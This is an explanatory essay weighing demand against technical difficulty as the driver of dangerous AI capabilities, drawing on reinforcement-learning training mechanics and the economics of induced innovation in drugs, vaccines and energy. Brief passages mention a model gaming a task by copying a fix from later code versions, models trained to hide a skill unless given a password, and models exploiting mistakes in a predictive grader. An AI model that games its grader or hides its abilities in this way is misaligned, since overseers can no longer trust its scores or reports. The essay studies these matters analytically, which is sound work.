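# Does demand or difficulty decide when dangerous AI capabilities appear?

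## The question and the background it needs

In research on AI risk, a dangerous capability is a skill that would let an AI model, or someone using it, cause severe harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists cyberattack, psychological manipulation, AI research, autonomous action, and chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge. The main cases are hacking, biology, mass persuasion and the automation of AI research.

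Researchers disagree about what decides when a model acquires a dangerous skill. Suppose a model released today cannot write an exploit, which is a program that uses a flaw in other software to break into it. One possible reason is that nobody has paid to teach the model this skill, and a developer who spent some months and some millions of dollars on it would succeed. Another is that nobody knows how to teach exploit-writing to a model of that general ability, so the skill will not appear until models improve. Two people who hold these views can look at the same failed test and expect quite different things of next year, because one will watch budgets and customers while the other watches the general progress of models. A third possibility is that the skill will appear without anyone paying for it, as a side effect of training for ordinary programming.

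### How a language model gains skills

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a continuation, using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one in stages. In pretraining, they run the network on billions or trillions of examples of text and other content and adjust the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Developers filter the data, but at this stage they do not try to specialise the model in any one subject. A base model learns something about both poetry and network security because the data include both.

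Post-training comes next and uses less computing power but much more human labour. One method is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show the model worked examples and adjust its weights so that its output resembles them. The other is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks itself and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. When a program can grade the attempts, by running code or checking a sum, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A simulated task and its grader together form a reinforcement learning environment. Either method counts as targeted training when the developer chooses the examples or tasks to improve one skill.

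The balance between pretraining and targeted training matters to this dispute because pretraining tends to improve many skills together, whereas targeted training mainly improves the ones the developer picked. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that in 2025, training against automatic graders produced so much capability per dollar that it took up computing power originally meant for pretraining. The more of a model's ability comes from this kind of training, the more buyers can decide which skills arrive first.

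### A number puzzle in the training loop

Countdown is a harmless puzzle that researchers often use for this sort of training. The model must combine a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using every number exactly once. For example, the numbers might be 12, 5, 4 and 3, and the target 25. Han, Hu and Liu (2026) use Countdown as one of four test tasks in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*.

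The model writes several attempts, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. Suppose one attempt is 12 + 5 + 4 + 3, which uses every number but comes to 24. Another is 5 × 5, which comes to 25 but uses one number twice and leaves out the rest. A third is 4 × (12 − 5) − 3, which is correct. The grader printed in *Right in the Right Way* (2026) is a few lines of code. It extracts the numbers from the expression and compares them with the list, rejects any character that is not arithmetic, calculates the value and checks it against the target. The first two attempts fail and the third passes. The grader contains no method for solving the puzzle and doesn't need one, because checking an answer is much easier than finding one.

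Training then has to turn passes and failures into changes in the weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek published one widely used recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model makes 16 attempts, and each attempt *i* receives a score relative to its group:

A*ᵢ* = (r*ᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here r*ᵢ* is the reward, say 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure (DeepSeek added a second reward for correct formatting, omitted here). If one attempt in 16 passes, the mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation about 0.242, so the pass scores about +3.87 and each failure about −0.26. If eight of the 16 pass, each pass scores +1 and each failure −1. The update makes the wording of high-scoring attempts slightly more probable and that of low-scoring attempts slightly less so. Then the loop starts again with new questions. DeepSeek used 32 questions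 for each update and ran 10,400 updates, or a little over five million attempts in total.

If none or all of the 16 attempts pass, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, report that several of them want a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, before they consider a task worth training on. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same problem on hard questions, and notes that one popular algorithm discards questions on which no attempt succeeds.

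If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶. At *p* = 2 per cent, that is about 28 per cent, and training gets going quickly. At one in a million, only about one group in 62,500 contains a success the model can learn from, and the developer may run out of money before the first one appears.

A developer can get around this by starting with easier puzzles, such as ones with three numbers instead of four. One source told Barber and Denain that tasks with a pass rate of zero become learnable after some training on the other tasks in the mix. The developer can also show the model worked solutions before practice begins. Both methods cost money, and money may not be enough. The first needs a series of easier tasks that leads up to the hard one, and the second needs a person or a stronger model able to write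 the solutions.

### Demand, difficulty and by-products

In this report, demand means what buyers, including criminals, would pay for a model to have a given skill. For example, a bank that wants to test its network and a gang that wants to extort the bank may both pay for a model that finds security flaws. Difficulty means what it would cost to give a model the skill with the methods, data and base models available at the time, and it is infinite if no known method works.

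Demand and difficulty can be compared because both are sums of money. Suppose it would cost 50 million dollars to give a model some skill, and buyers would pay only 10 million, so nobody sells it. The skill could arrive because demand rises to 60 million, or because better base models bring the cost down to 5 million. Few people would dispute this accounting, but they disagree about which of the two figures has been changing and which will change next.

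A by-product is a skill that a model gains from training funded to meet demand for other skills. By-products are hard to attribute to either demand or difficulty, because a model can gain such a skill even when there is no demand for it.

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can refuse to meet a customer's demand for a skill. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and train further, the refused customer can pay for the targeted training himself, starting from a base model that someone else financed. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can also reduce the difficulty for latecomers. Bengio and colleagues point out that distillation is cheap but cannot by itself advance the state of the art, since the stronger model must already exist. Developing a skill may therefore cost the first buyer much more than the second.

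The word "cannot" in the opening example needs care, because a model that fails a test may lack the skill, or the testers may have failed to bring it out. Elicitation means getting the best performance a model can give. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* mentions methods such as carefully written prompts and access to outside tools. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company framework that goes further and includes fine-tuning the model on the capability being tested, with effort matched to the resources of likely attackers. The elicitation gap is the difference between what an evaluation measures and what a determined user could get from the same model. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) conclude in *Frontier Lag* that a claim about a model's abilities applies only to one test configuration unless it states how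 the testers elicited them.

Once elicitation includes training, it is hard to distinguish from teaching. *The Elicitation Game* avoids this problem by training models to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password. The researchers therefore know the skill is there and can measure how well various techniques recover it without the password. With ordinary models, they don't know this in advance. A skill that appears after a few dozen training examples was probably already present in some form, but if it takes five million graded attempts, one can reasonably say either that the training taught the skill or that it drew the skill out. The ambiguity matters here because people who stress demand tend to describe targeted training as drawing out what models already have.

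### Three claims and what each predicts

The first claim, demand gating, is that the skill was already within reach and appears when somebody decides to train for it. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post that describes its argument as speculative and claims no inside information, argues that current models have "a huge amount of excess capacity" and that performance on any task with a workable grader can rise dramatically, in a very short time, once a laboratory makes the effort. On this view, progress is limited mainly by the supply of training environments and some starting examples, and much less by the size of the base model.

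The case for difficulty gating starts with the group of 16 failures. If a model never succeeds at a task, a larger budget for that task mostly produces more failures, and worked examples help only if the model can generalize from them. To start succeeding, the model needs more general ability, which comes from better pretraining and better methods. No one paying for a single skill could afford those alone.

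The by-product claim is that the dangerous skill develops alongside useful ones because they rely on mostly the same abilities. For example, a programmer who traces how a bug corrupts memory in order to fix it has already done much of the work needed to exploit it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) make this claim about one Anthropic model in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They attribute its hacking skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, not to explicit training. The blog post disputes this account.

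The three claims lead to different expectations about what an observer would see.

| Situation | Demand gating | Difficulty gating | By-product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer targets the skill on an existing base model | Sharp jump | Little gain for the money | Some gain, on top of what useful training already gave |
| General ability rises and nobody targets the skill | Roughly flat | Still modest, but now cheap to teach | Rises if the related useful skills rise |
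| A developer trains hard on a related useful skill | Roughly flat | Little gain unless general ability rises too | Rises, whether or not anyone wants it |
| Nobody will pay for the skill | It does not appear | It does not appear, or appears late | It appears anyway |

Real cases are harder to sort than the table suggests. A jump straight after targeted training fits demand gating, but it also fits difficulty gating if the base model had just become good enough for its attempts to succeed occasionally. The blog post's author concedes something close to this, since he or she thinks earlier training in software engineering got the model past the "exploration barrier", the stage at which no attempt earns a reward. A single jump is therefore weak evidence for either side. A better test would be to apply the same targeted training to base models of different ability, and different amounts of targeted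 training to one base model, and see which makes the larger difference.

Spending is also weak evidence of what caused progress. Buyers prefer to pay for skills that models already partly have, so spending and progress will tend to rise together even where the money contributed little. Outsiders also seldom know what a developer trained on. Barber and Denain describe the market for environments as largely hidden from outsiders, so much of the argument relies on inference from test scores.

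### A weak and a strong form of the demand claim

The claim that demand decides has a weak form and a much stronger one. The weak form is that payment changes the order in which skills arrive and when they arrive. If two skills are about equally hard and customers want only one of them, developers will train that one first, and the other may come years later. Someone who thinks difficulty decides can accept this, provided that these shifts are small compared with the time it takes for general progress to make the skills possible.

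The strong form is that payment is the only obstacle for any skill near the reach of current models. This claim risks being empty, because if a well-funded attempt fails, a defender can always reply that the skill was not near enough. Avoiding this requires a measure of nearness that does not depend on the attempt's outcome. The pass rates from Barber and Denain's interviews suggest that a skill could count as near if the model, before any targeted training, succeeds at least once in 128 attempts or does reliably well on an easier version of the task.

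Even with nearness defined this way, the strong form could be false. Performance might level off well short of what an attacker needs. The model might learn to score well without doing the task, as when a model asked to fix a program looks up later versions of the code and copies the fix. Or a skill learned in simulation might not carry over to real targets.

The answer may also differ between dangerous capabilities. Hacking suits the training loop well, since a program can easily check whether another program crashed or a protected file was opened. In biology, a grader can mark exam questions, but testing whether a laboratory procedure works takes a real experiment, which can go no faster than the living cells involved. Training for persuasion needs people whose opinions can change, or a simulation of them that is good enough to train against. AI research is mixed, because software can time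 a training run, but the worth of a research idea may stay unclear for a year. Demand gating could therefore be roughly right about hacking and wrong about biology. The related useful capabilities that might produce a dangerous one as a by-product also differ from field to field.

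## What economic theory predicts

Economists have debated for most of a century why some technologies get invented and others don't. Some emphasize demand from buyers, while others emphasize how difficult the state of science makes an invention. None of their models explains how a language model becomes able to write exploits, but they are useful because they put demand and difficulty into one equation, which makes clear what each side has to assume.

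### Expensive labour and limited research

Economists use the term induced innovation for the hypothesis that changes in prices or demand steer what people invent. It began with *The Theory of Wages* (1932), in which the British economist John Hicks asked why so many inventions save labour. He argued that European capital had grown faster than the European workforce, which made labour relatively expensive, and that a change in relative prices is "itself a spur to invention" of ways to use less of the expensive input.

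W. E. G. Salter thought the argument was confused. Rosenberg (1969), in *The Direction of Technological Change*, quotes his 1960 reply that "the entrepreneur is interested in reducing costs in total". A competitive firm hires workers until the last one adds only as much to the value of its output as he is paid, and it buys machinery the same way. At that point no input is expensive relative to what it adds. A dollar saved on coal is worth as much as a dollar saved on wages, so higher wages give the firm no reason to look for labour-saving ideas in particular.

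Rosenberg, an economic historian, agreed that the ultimate incentive is money, but firms always want to cut costs, so that desire cannot explain why one improvement came before another. He looked for the explanation in bottlenecks. In the 1890s, bicycle makers began shaping the outside of wheel hubs with a tool that worked faster than their drills could bore the inside. To remove this bottleneck, they adopted a drill that gunmakers had already used on barrels, with an oil channel that cooled its cutting edge. Similarly, an AI company that wants revenue will take it from any skill, so nobody could predict from that desire alone whether the company will train its model for tax law or for exploits.

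Thirtle and Ruttan (1986), in *The Role of Demand and Supply in the Generation and Diffusion*, survey the replies to Salter and consider his objection a matter of definition. He treated every design that existing science allowed as already available to the firm, so developing a new one counted as choosing among known methods. They credit a more substantial reply to Hans Binswanger. Research is costly, so a firm has to choose where to look, and the total it expects to spend on each input should guide that choice. Suppose a firm spends $70 million on wages and $5 million on fuel. A 10 per cent saving is worth $7 million on wages and $0.5 million on fuel. If the two savings cost the same to find, the firm should look for the wage saving. If the fuel saving costs a twentieth as much to find, it returns more per dollar of research, and a firm short of research money should start there.

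Charles Kennedy drew this trade-off as a curve in 1964. His innovation possibilities frontier is a menu of improvements: the faster a firm raises the productivity of labour, the slower it can raise that of capital. In the version that Acemoglu (2001) gives in *Factor Prices and Technical Change*, the firm picks the point on the menu with the highest

R = s × a + (1 − s) × b

where a is the growth rate of labour's productivity, b that of capital's, s is labour's share of income and R is the growth in output from unchanged inputs. Say the menu offers either a = 2 and b = 1 per cent, or a = 1 and b = 2.5 per cent. When labour's share is one half, the choices yield 1.5 and 1.75, so the firm improves its capital. When labour's share is 70 per cent, they yield 1.7 and 1.45, and it improves labour. The share s does the work of demand here, and the menu that of difficulty.

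### The size of the market

Hicks and Kennedy wrote about the prices of inputs, whereas Jacob Schmookler studied how invention responds to the amount people buy. In *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge* (1962), he compared about a century of American railway patents with railway investment and share prices, and found that the three rose and fell together. Share prices reached their all-time peak in 1908, investment in 1911 and patents in 1912. Patents generally changed direction one to three years after investment, but they should have changed first if new inventions had set off the investment booms. Since the patent office took a year or two to grant a patent, Schmookler concluded that invention and investment moved at about the same time.

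He also studied farming, paper making and oil refining, and he did not see scientific discoveries playing an obvious part in triggering important inventions in any of the four industries. He allowed that science sometimes had a "permissive role", especially in oil and paper, where many inventions depended on chemistry. This concedes a lot to difficulty gating, which is a claim about what the state of knowledge permits. His method also favours demand, because patents record what inventors managed to make and so leave out a device that every railway wanted but nobody could build.

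In *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, Scherer repeated Schmookler's comparison using the patents of 443 American corporations, classified by the industry that would use each invention. The correlations between an industry's investment and the inventions made for it were lower than Schmookler's but still substantial. Thirtle and Ruttan add that Scherer found a considerably weaker link for industrial materials than for capital goods. He also explained the differences between industries much better when he included a measure of how rich a body of knowledge each could draw on. This suggests that demand and available knowledge both have some effect on invention.

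### Acemoglu's two effects

From 1998, Daron Acemoglu combined the two strands in models of directed technical change, in which profit determines which technologies improve. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes a price effect, which draws inventors towards technologies that use scarce inputs, and a market-size effect, which draws them towards technologies that use abundant ones. The derivation here follows his 2001 paper but uses simpler symbols.

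A simple model has two groups of workers, with L₁ people in group 1 and L₂ in group 2. Group 1 makes a good that sells at price p₁, group 2 makes one that sells at p₂, and each group uses machines that the other cannot. Whoever invents a machine has a monopoly on it. Which group will inventors design machines for?

Start with how many copies of one machine the makers of good 1 will rent. If they already have x copies, one more adds goods worth p₁(L₁/x)^β, where β is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how quickly further copies lose their usefulness. They keep renting until this equals the rent, χ:

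p₁(L₁/x)^β = χ, and therefore x = L₁(p₁/χ)^(1/β)

Twice as many workers will rent twice as many machines. A monopolist who faces this demand earns most by charging the cost of making a copy divided by 1 − β. Acemoglu picks units in which a copy costs 1 − β to make, so the rent is 1 and the profit on each copy is β. The inventor's profit per period is then

π₁ = β × p₁^(1/β) × L₁

and the same formula holds for group 2. If profits stay level and the interest rate is r, owning the design is worth V₁ = π₁/r. In the ratio of the two values, β and r cancel as multipliers:

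V₂/V₁ = (p₂/p₁)^(1/β) × (L₂/L₁)

The ratio of prices gives the price effect, since a machine is worth more if it helps make a more expensive good. The ratio of workers gives the market-size effect, since a machine is worth more if more people can use it.

These effects pull against each other. If group 2 grows, the market for its machines grows too, but its good becomes more plentiful and the price falls. How far it falls follows from the condition that buyers take everything both groups make:

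(p₂/p₁)^(1/β) = k × [(N₂ × L₂)/(N₁ × L₁)]^(−1/σ)

Here N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of machine types each group already has, and k reflects how much buyers want each good. The remaining symbol, σ, is the elasticity of substitution: the percentage by which employers shift from one group to the other when their relative wage changes by one per cent. It is high when either group can easily do the other's work. Putting this price into the previous equation gives

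V₂/V₁ = k × (N₂/N₁)^(−1/σ) × (L₂/L₁)^((σ − 1)/σ)

The exponent on L₂/L₁ is positive if σ, the elasticity of substitution, is above 1 and negative if it is below 1, so σ determines which effect is larger. The table shows what happens if group 2 doubles and everything else stays the same.

| σ | Market-size effect | Price effect | Value of inventing for group 2, relative to group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
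| 2 | × 2 | × 0.71 | × 1.41 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 0.5 | unchanged |
| 0.5 | × 2 | × 0.25 | × 0.5 |

For AI, the groups could be customers who want different skills, and the machines could be models trained to supply them. The analogy is loose, since Acemoglu was mostly thinking about college graduates. Still, copying a trained model costs almost nothing, so market size should matter a lot. Ten thousand customers who would each pay $2,000 are worth as much as one intelligence agency that would pay $20 million, if a seller can reach them all. Substitution matters once a skill's output becomes plentiful. If buyers of stolen card numbers have little use for more of them, the price collapses as AI-assisted theft spreads, and so there is less incentive to train models for it.

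### Research costs and path dependence

The calculation so far covers only the value of an invention. Kennedy's frontier deals poorly with the cost, a weakness William Nordhaus criticized in 1973. Firms in Kennedy's model pay nothing for research, and the improvements available to them stay the same whatever they have already used, whereas in practice the easy ideas run out. Thirtle and Ruttan quote an earlier remark by Nordhaus that such a model is consistent with competitive firms only if "a new book of blueprints falls from the sky every period".

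Acemoglu's answer is to make research use up scientists, of whom there are only so many. If S₂ scientists work for group 2, the number of new machine types they produce each year is

η₂ × N₂^((1 + δ)/2) × N₁^((1 − δ)/2) × S₂

The symbol η₂ stands for how easy research in that field is, and δ, between 0 and 1, for how far the field depends on its own past. At δ = 0, earlier work in either field helps both equally. At δ = 1, each field builds only on itself. Scientists move between the fields until neither offers a better return, and at that point

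N₂/N₁ = K × (η₂/η₁)^(σ/(1 − δσ)) × (L₂/L₁)^((σ − 1)/(1 − δσ))

where K again depends on buyers' tastes and δσ has to be less than 1. This is the dispute in a single line, with ease of research in one bracket and market size in another.

If σ is 1.5 and δ is 0, doubling the relative size of a field's market gives it 1.4 times as many machine types relative to the other field, and doubling its relative ease gives it 2.8 times as many. If δ is 0.5 instead, the same changes give 4 times and 64 times as many. Tastes also enter through K, with their own exponent, so we can't conclude from these figures that ease always counts for more. Path dependence magnifies small advantages, so a skill's large lead over another is poor evidence that its market was far larger or that it was far easier. If δσ reaches 1, there is no stable balance and the leading field can keep extending its lead. Acemoglu wrote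 that existing data could not determine δ, though studies of patent citations suggested it was above zero.

Nordhaus's complaint still partly applies. Acemoglu's model treats scientists as scarce, but it takes η, which reflects how easy each field is, as given and doesn't explain why some fields are easier than others. His equation also assumes that every additional scientist produces something, while a developer whose model fails every attempt has no such guarantee. Directed technical change is therefore a better guide to skills already within reach than to skills that may not be, and the two sides disagree about which dangerous skills are within reach.

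### When would anyone pay?

A developer who decides skill by skill can use a simpler comparison. If V is demand for the skill and C is its difficulty, given everything the developer already has, the developer trains for the skill when V is greater than C. This rule leaves out the law, the developer's conscience and the fact that no seller collects everything buyers would be willing to pay. Because of these factors, V has to exceed C by some margin before the developer trains for the skill.

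Suppose coding is worth $1 billion to buyers, far more than it costs to train, so developers train for it regardless of what happens with other capabilities. Suppose also that exploit writing is worth $20 million and would cost $50 million to train on its own.

| Situation | V, exploit writing | C, exploit writing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help from other training | $20m | $50m | Nobody pays |
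| Demand for exploits triples | $60m | $50m | Someone pays |
| Training for coding does most of the work | $20m | $10m | Someone pays |
| Training for coding does all of it | $20m | $0 | The skill is a by-product |

An outsider who saw only that a developer had paid for exploit training could not tell the second row from the third. In the third row, both sides can also say they were right. Demand for exploits stayed at $20 million, and the skill became worth training because its cost fell, but the cost fell because customers had paid for coding. Demand for coding was decisive in this case, while demand for exploits only had to exceed $10 million.

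V no longer appears in the last row. A developer that objected to the skill would have to spend money to keep it out, and refusing to sell exploit training would have no effect.

Economists call a benefit that spreads from one activity to another a spillover. Let s be the share of the $50 million cost that training for coding saves. The remaining cost is $50 million × (1 − s), which falls below the $20 million of demand once s exceeds 0.6. If demand were $40 million, s would only have to exceed 0.2, and if it were $1 million, s would have to exceed 0.98. Demand for the dangerous skill therefore matters a good deal when spillovers are modest but hardly at all when they are nearly complete.

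Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg explain in *General Purpose Technologies* (1995) why such spillovers can be very large. A general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine or the semiconductor, has uses across many industries, keeps improving, and makes research in the industries that use it more productive. Each industry that finds a use for better chips enlarges the market for them, which gives chipmakers more reason to improve them, and every other industry benefits without having paid. Base models fit this description fairly well. People who want translations, legal summaries or working code together finance a better base model, which also lowers C for exploit writing. No buyer of exploits could have paid for that model alone, so difficulty can seem independent of demand to anyone who studies a single skill.

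### What a cheap grader saves

C includes the cost of checking whether an attempt succeeded, which varies enormously between skills. DeepSeek's published recipe involved about 5.3 million attempts. At an invented price of a tenth of a cent for a program to check each one, checking them all costs about $5,300. At $10 for an expert's judgement, it costs $53 million, more than the whole budget for exploit training in the example above. At $500 for a laboratory experiment, it costs nearly $2.7 billion.

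Delay may be an even greater obstacle. The recipe made 10,400 updates in sequence, and each had to wait until its attempts were graded. If grading takes a minute and all attempts in an update are graded at once, the waiting totals about a week. If grading takes a week, as it easily might for an experiment with growing cells, the total is 200 years. A developer could use far fewer updates, but even a hundred would take about two years.

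Grading a model's attempts is cheap for exploit writing and expensive for laboratory biology. Experiments take time and materials, and they can fail because of contamination or handling errors even when the written procedure is sound, so the developer needs repeated trials to get one reliable grade. The developer could instead use a program that predicts results from past experiments, but a model that practises against this program will also learn to exploit its mistakes, making a high score weaker evidence of skill. A company that builds automated laboratories to discover drugs could in time lower the cost of experiments for everyone with access to them, including people who intend harm.

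How easily a task can be graded is part of its difficulty, whatever effect it has on sales. The demand claim, as the blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* puts it, predicts rapid gains only on tasks with a workable grader, which is a condition about difficulty. Someone who accepts that condition concedes that demand alone does not decide when capabilities appear. They are claiming only that a large class of tasks is easy enough for demand to decide.

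### Which of the two varies more

Since V and C jointly determine which skills developers train, "demand or difficulty" only makes sense as a question about whether variation in demand or in difficulty explains more of the outcome. Schmookler described his problem in 1962 as the relative influence of *changes* in demand and in supply. Suppose the cost of training a hundred different skills ranged from $5 million to $20 million, while their value to buyers ranged from $100,000 to $1 billion. Someone who knew only the values could predict almost perfectly which skills developers would train. If the values were all alike and the costs ranged from $1 million to infinity, the prediction would require knowing the costs. For the same hundred skills, demand could also explain why coding came before poetry while difficulty explained why neither came in 2015.

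Demand and difficulty probably don't move independently, which makes them harder to compare. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) models a worker who has to spend some of her own time supervising an AI tool. She gains from the tool only if an hour of supervision yields more than she could produce in that hour on the same mix of tasks, and only if her job needs that mix. Near this threshold, a small improvement in the tool greatly increases its use. The paper covers what workers adopt in lawful office work, not what developers train for. But if buyers of exploits behave similarly, a modest fall in difficulty could make demand rise suddenly.

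Whether demand or difficulty appears to matter more also depends on the length of the period studied. In the 1960s, HINDSIGHT, a study for the US Defense Department, traced the research behind 20 weapons systems over 20 years and concluded that military need had motivated most of it. Two studies for the National Science Foundation looked further back and, as Thirtle and Ruttan report, found that science had mattered much more. Something similar can happen with AI over much shorter periods. Over six months in which base models barely change, differences between skills may come mostly from what developers chose to train. Over five years, a skill that was impossible to teach at any price can become teachable for a few million dollars, while the number of people who would pay for it stays much the same.

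## What happened when demand for a technology rose

Sales and inventions tend to rise together, but this correlation alone cannot show that demand causes invention, because better drugs also sell more. To isolate the effect of demand, economists need cases where it changed for reasons unrelated to the science, such as baby booms, vaccination rules and energy crises. They can then measure how much invention followed and how soon.

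### An ageing population and its medicines

Americans born in the baby boom were mostly under 30 in the 1970s and mostly between 30 and 60 in the two decades after that. As they aged, income moved away from the age groups that use the most antibiotics and towards those that use the most antivirals. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used this shift to test the market-size effect on 33 categories of prescription drug. For each category they calculated a potential market:

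M = sum over age groups of (u × i)

Here i is the income of an age group in a given five-year period, and u is the share of that income the group spends on the drug category. The values of u come from household surveys of 1996 to 1998 and stay fixed. Suppose young adults spend 0.1 per cent of their income on a category and older people spend 0.4 per cent, and each group earns $1,000 billion. The potential market is then $5 billion. If the young group's income falls to $900 billion and the older group's rises to $1,300 billion, the potential market becomes $6.1 billion. Better drugs cannot explain the increase, because only the population and its income have changed.

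They then fitted an equation to approvals by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator:

log(expected approvals) = α × log M + category effect + period effect

The category effect removes lasting differences between categories, such as one disease being harder to treat than another. The period effect removes whatever sped up or slowed down all drug research at once. After both adjustments, the elasticity, α, was 3.5 for drugs with a new active ingredient, meaning that a 1 per cent larger potential market was associated with 3.5 per cent more approvals. It was 3.8 for all drugs except generics, which are copies of drugs whose patents have expired, and 6.2 with generics included.

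Science could still explain this result if research happened to become easier in the same categories that were gaining patients. Acemoglu and Linn checked this by controlling for each category's public research funding, and the estimate for non-generic drugs barely changed. A more serious weakness is that the result depends heavily on one category, antibiotics. Without it, the estimate for non-generic drugs fell from 3.8 to 1.7, and neither that estimate nor the one for new ingredients remained statistically significant.

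*Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2014) found a far smaller effect. It used drug sales in 14 countries from 1997 to 2007 to estimate what each new drug would earn over its lifetime. To exclude sales created by the new drugs themselves, it counted only the revenue predicted by population, deaths from each disease and national income. The average elasticity was 0.23, so a class of drugs with 10 per cent more revenue gets about 2 per cent more new drugs. Assuming the same elasticity for every class lowered the estimate to 0.10.

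It takes about $2.5 billion of extra lifetime revenue, or roughly $200 million a year for 20 years, to bring about one more new drug. At an elasticity of 0.23, that is more than four times what the average drug earns. The gap is evidence about difficulty. In the model Dubois and colleagues use, companies keep entering a market until revenue just covers their fixed costs. If every drug cost the same to develop, twice the revenue would support twice as many drugs. An elasticity well below one therefore means that the cost per drug rises as the market grows. Companies may be spending more on each drug to beat their rivals, or the easy discoveries may have run out. The estimate cannot separate these two explanations.

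### Projects already on the shelf

Drug companies can see population ageing coming decades ahead, but Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, studied sudden policy changes. In 1986 the American government created a fund that shielded manufacturers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 federal health officials recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to cover flu vaccination. Officials wanted more people to receive existing vaccines, but the policies also made it more profitable to develop new ones against six diseases (counting measles, mumps and rubella as one, and diphtheria and tetanus as another).

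She compared these six with 26 diseases that the policies did not affect. Each affected disease had about 0.5 new clinical trials a year before the policies and gained another 1.2 to 1.3 a year, starting roughly a year after each policy. Approvals of new vaccines did not change for six years and then rose by 0.3 to 0.4 a year per disease. That delay fits the seven or eight years a vaccine usually takes to go from the start of clinical trials to approval.

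Companies spent only a small part of the new revenue on research. A trial has an expected cost of about $16 million, so 1.2 extra trials a year cost about $19 million for each disease. The hepatitis B and flu policies raised expected annual revenue by an average of $308 million, so companies spent about 6 cents on trials for each new dollar. Finkelstein suggests that one reason they spent so little is that they had a limited number of products they could easily and cheaply put into trials.

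Clinical trials, in which people receive the vaccine, come late in development. She found no clear increase at two earlier stages, animal tests and patent filings, even when she allowed for delays of up to ten years. Her data on these stages are poor, so she could not rule out an increase of about half an animal trial a year per disease, but she could rule out a response as large as the one in clinical trials. In the first three years, almost all the new clinical trials came from companies that already sold a vaccine. These companies are more likely to own projects that did well enough in animal tests but were stopped because nobody expected them to make money.

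Demand can have a large effect even when it only leads to the completion of existing projects. In an earlier version of the research, *Health Policy and Technological Change*, Finkelstein estimated that the policies accounted for 70 per cent of later investment in vaccines against the affected diseases. When Medicare began to pay for flu vaccines, the best one had an efficacy of 58 per cent, although experts considered 85 per cent technically feasible. In 2003 the FDA approved a nasal spray, the first new flu vaccine since 1978, with an efficacy of 85 per cent in healthy adults. Finkelstein attributes the spray to the Medicare policy, but this requires extrapolating beyond the years in her data. Also, at the start of 2004 the FDA had not yet approved the spray for the elderly, whose demand had supposedly led to it.

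The response also varied under a single policy. After the lawsuit fund began, trials of whooping cough vaccines rose from 0.5 a year in 1983–86 to 2.25 a year in 1996–99, and trials of diphtheria-tetanus vaccines rose from 0.25 to 2.75. Trials of measles, mumps and rubella vaccines stayed at 0.25. Perhaps companies had worried less about lawsuits over these vaccines, or had fewer improvements ready to test.

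Energy research also responded quickly to the oil crisis of 1973. American inventors applied for 10 solar energy patents in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975, according to *Lessons From Patents* (Popp, 2003). Solar science is unlikely to have advanced enough in three years to explain that rise. In an earlier draft, *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (1999), Popp suggests that the know-how for many of these devices existed before the crisis, and that inventors took some of it "off the shelf" once high prices made it worth selling. Applying for a patent is also cheap, so inventors tend to file early, and patent counts therefore show a faster response than counts of finished products would.

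Popp estimates that a 10 per cent rise in energy prices eventually increases energy patenting by about 3.5 per cent. In his model, inventors judge future prices by a weighted average of past ones, so the response is gradual, and about 17 per cent of the remaining adjustment happens each year. Half of the effect arrives within 3.7 years and about 61 per cent within five. Ley, Stucki and Woerter used data from 18 rich countries over 30 years and found almost the same response, with 3.4 per cent more green innovations when average energy prices over the previous five years were 10 per cent higher.

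### Changes in direction and diminishing returns

Higher demand for one technology can draw effort away from others without increasing the total. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1998), in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, studied household appliances, including air conditioners and gas water heaters. They described each model on sale by features such as price and energy use, and estimated how the combinations manufacturers could offer changed over time. Energy prices did not affect the overall pace of improvement, but they did affect its direction for some of the products.

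The typical air conditioner sold at the retailer Sears became much cheaper between 1960 and 1980 but not much more efficient, according to Acemoglu and Linn's summary of work by Newell and colleagues. In the 1980s, after the energy crises, its price changed little and its efficiency rose a lot. Newell and colleagues found that better technology halved the combined cost of buying and running air conditioners over the whole period. They also concluded that a sizeable part of the efficiency gains would have come without higher energy prices or new regulations. Efficiency responded much more strongly to energy prices after product labelling rules took effect, presumably because buyers could now compare running costs in the shop.

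When Acemoglu and Linn dropped the period effect from their analysis of drug data, so that growth of the whole drug market also counted, the elasticity of new ingredients with respect to market size fell from 3.5 to 0.4. They caution that many other things changed over those decades, but the drop is what one would expect if a growing category mostly attracts research that would otherwise have gone to another category. Vaccines may have been different, since Finkelstein found no slowdown in trials for diseases that the policies did not target. She argues that a new trial mainly requires money and volunteers, and that drug companies have enough of both. An AI developer with a fixed supply of chips and researchers would have to meet new demand by taking them from other work, at least until it could buy or hire more.

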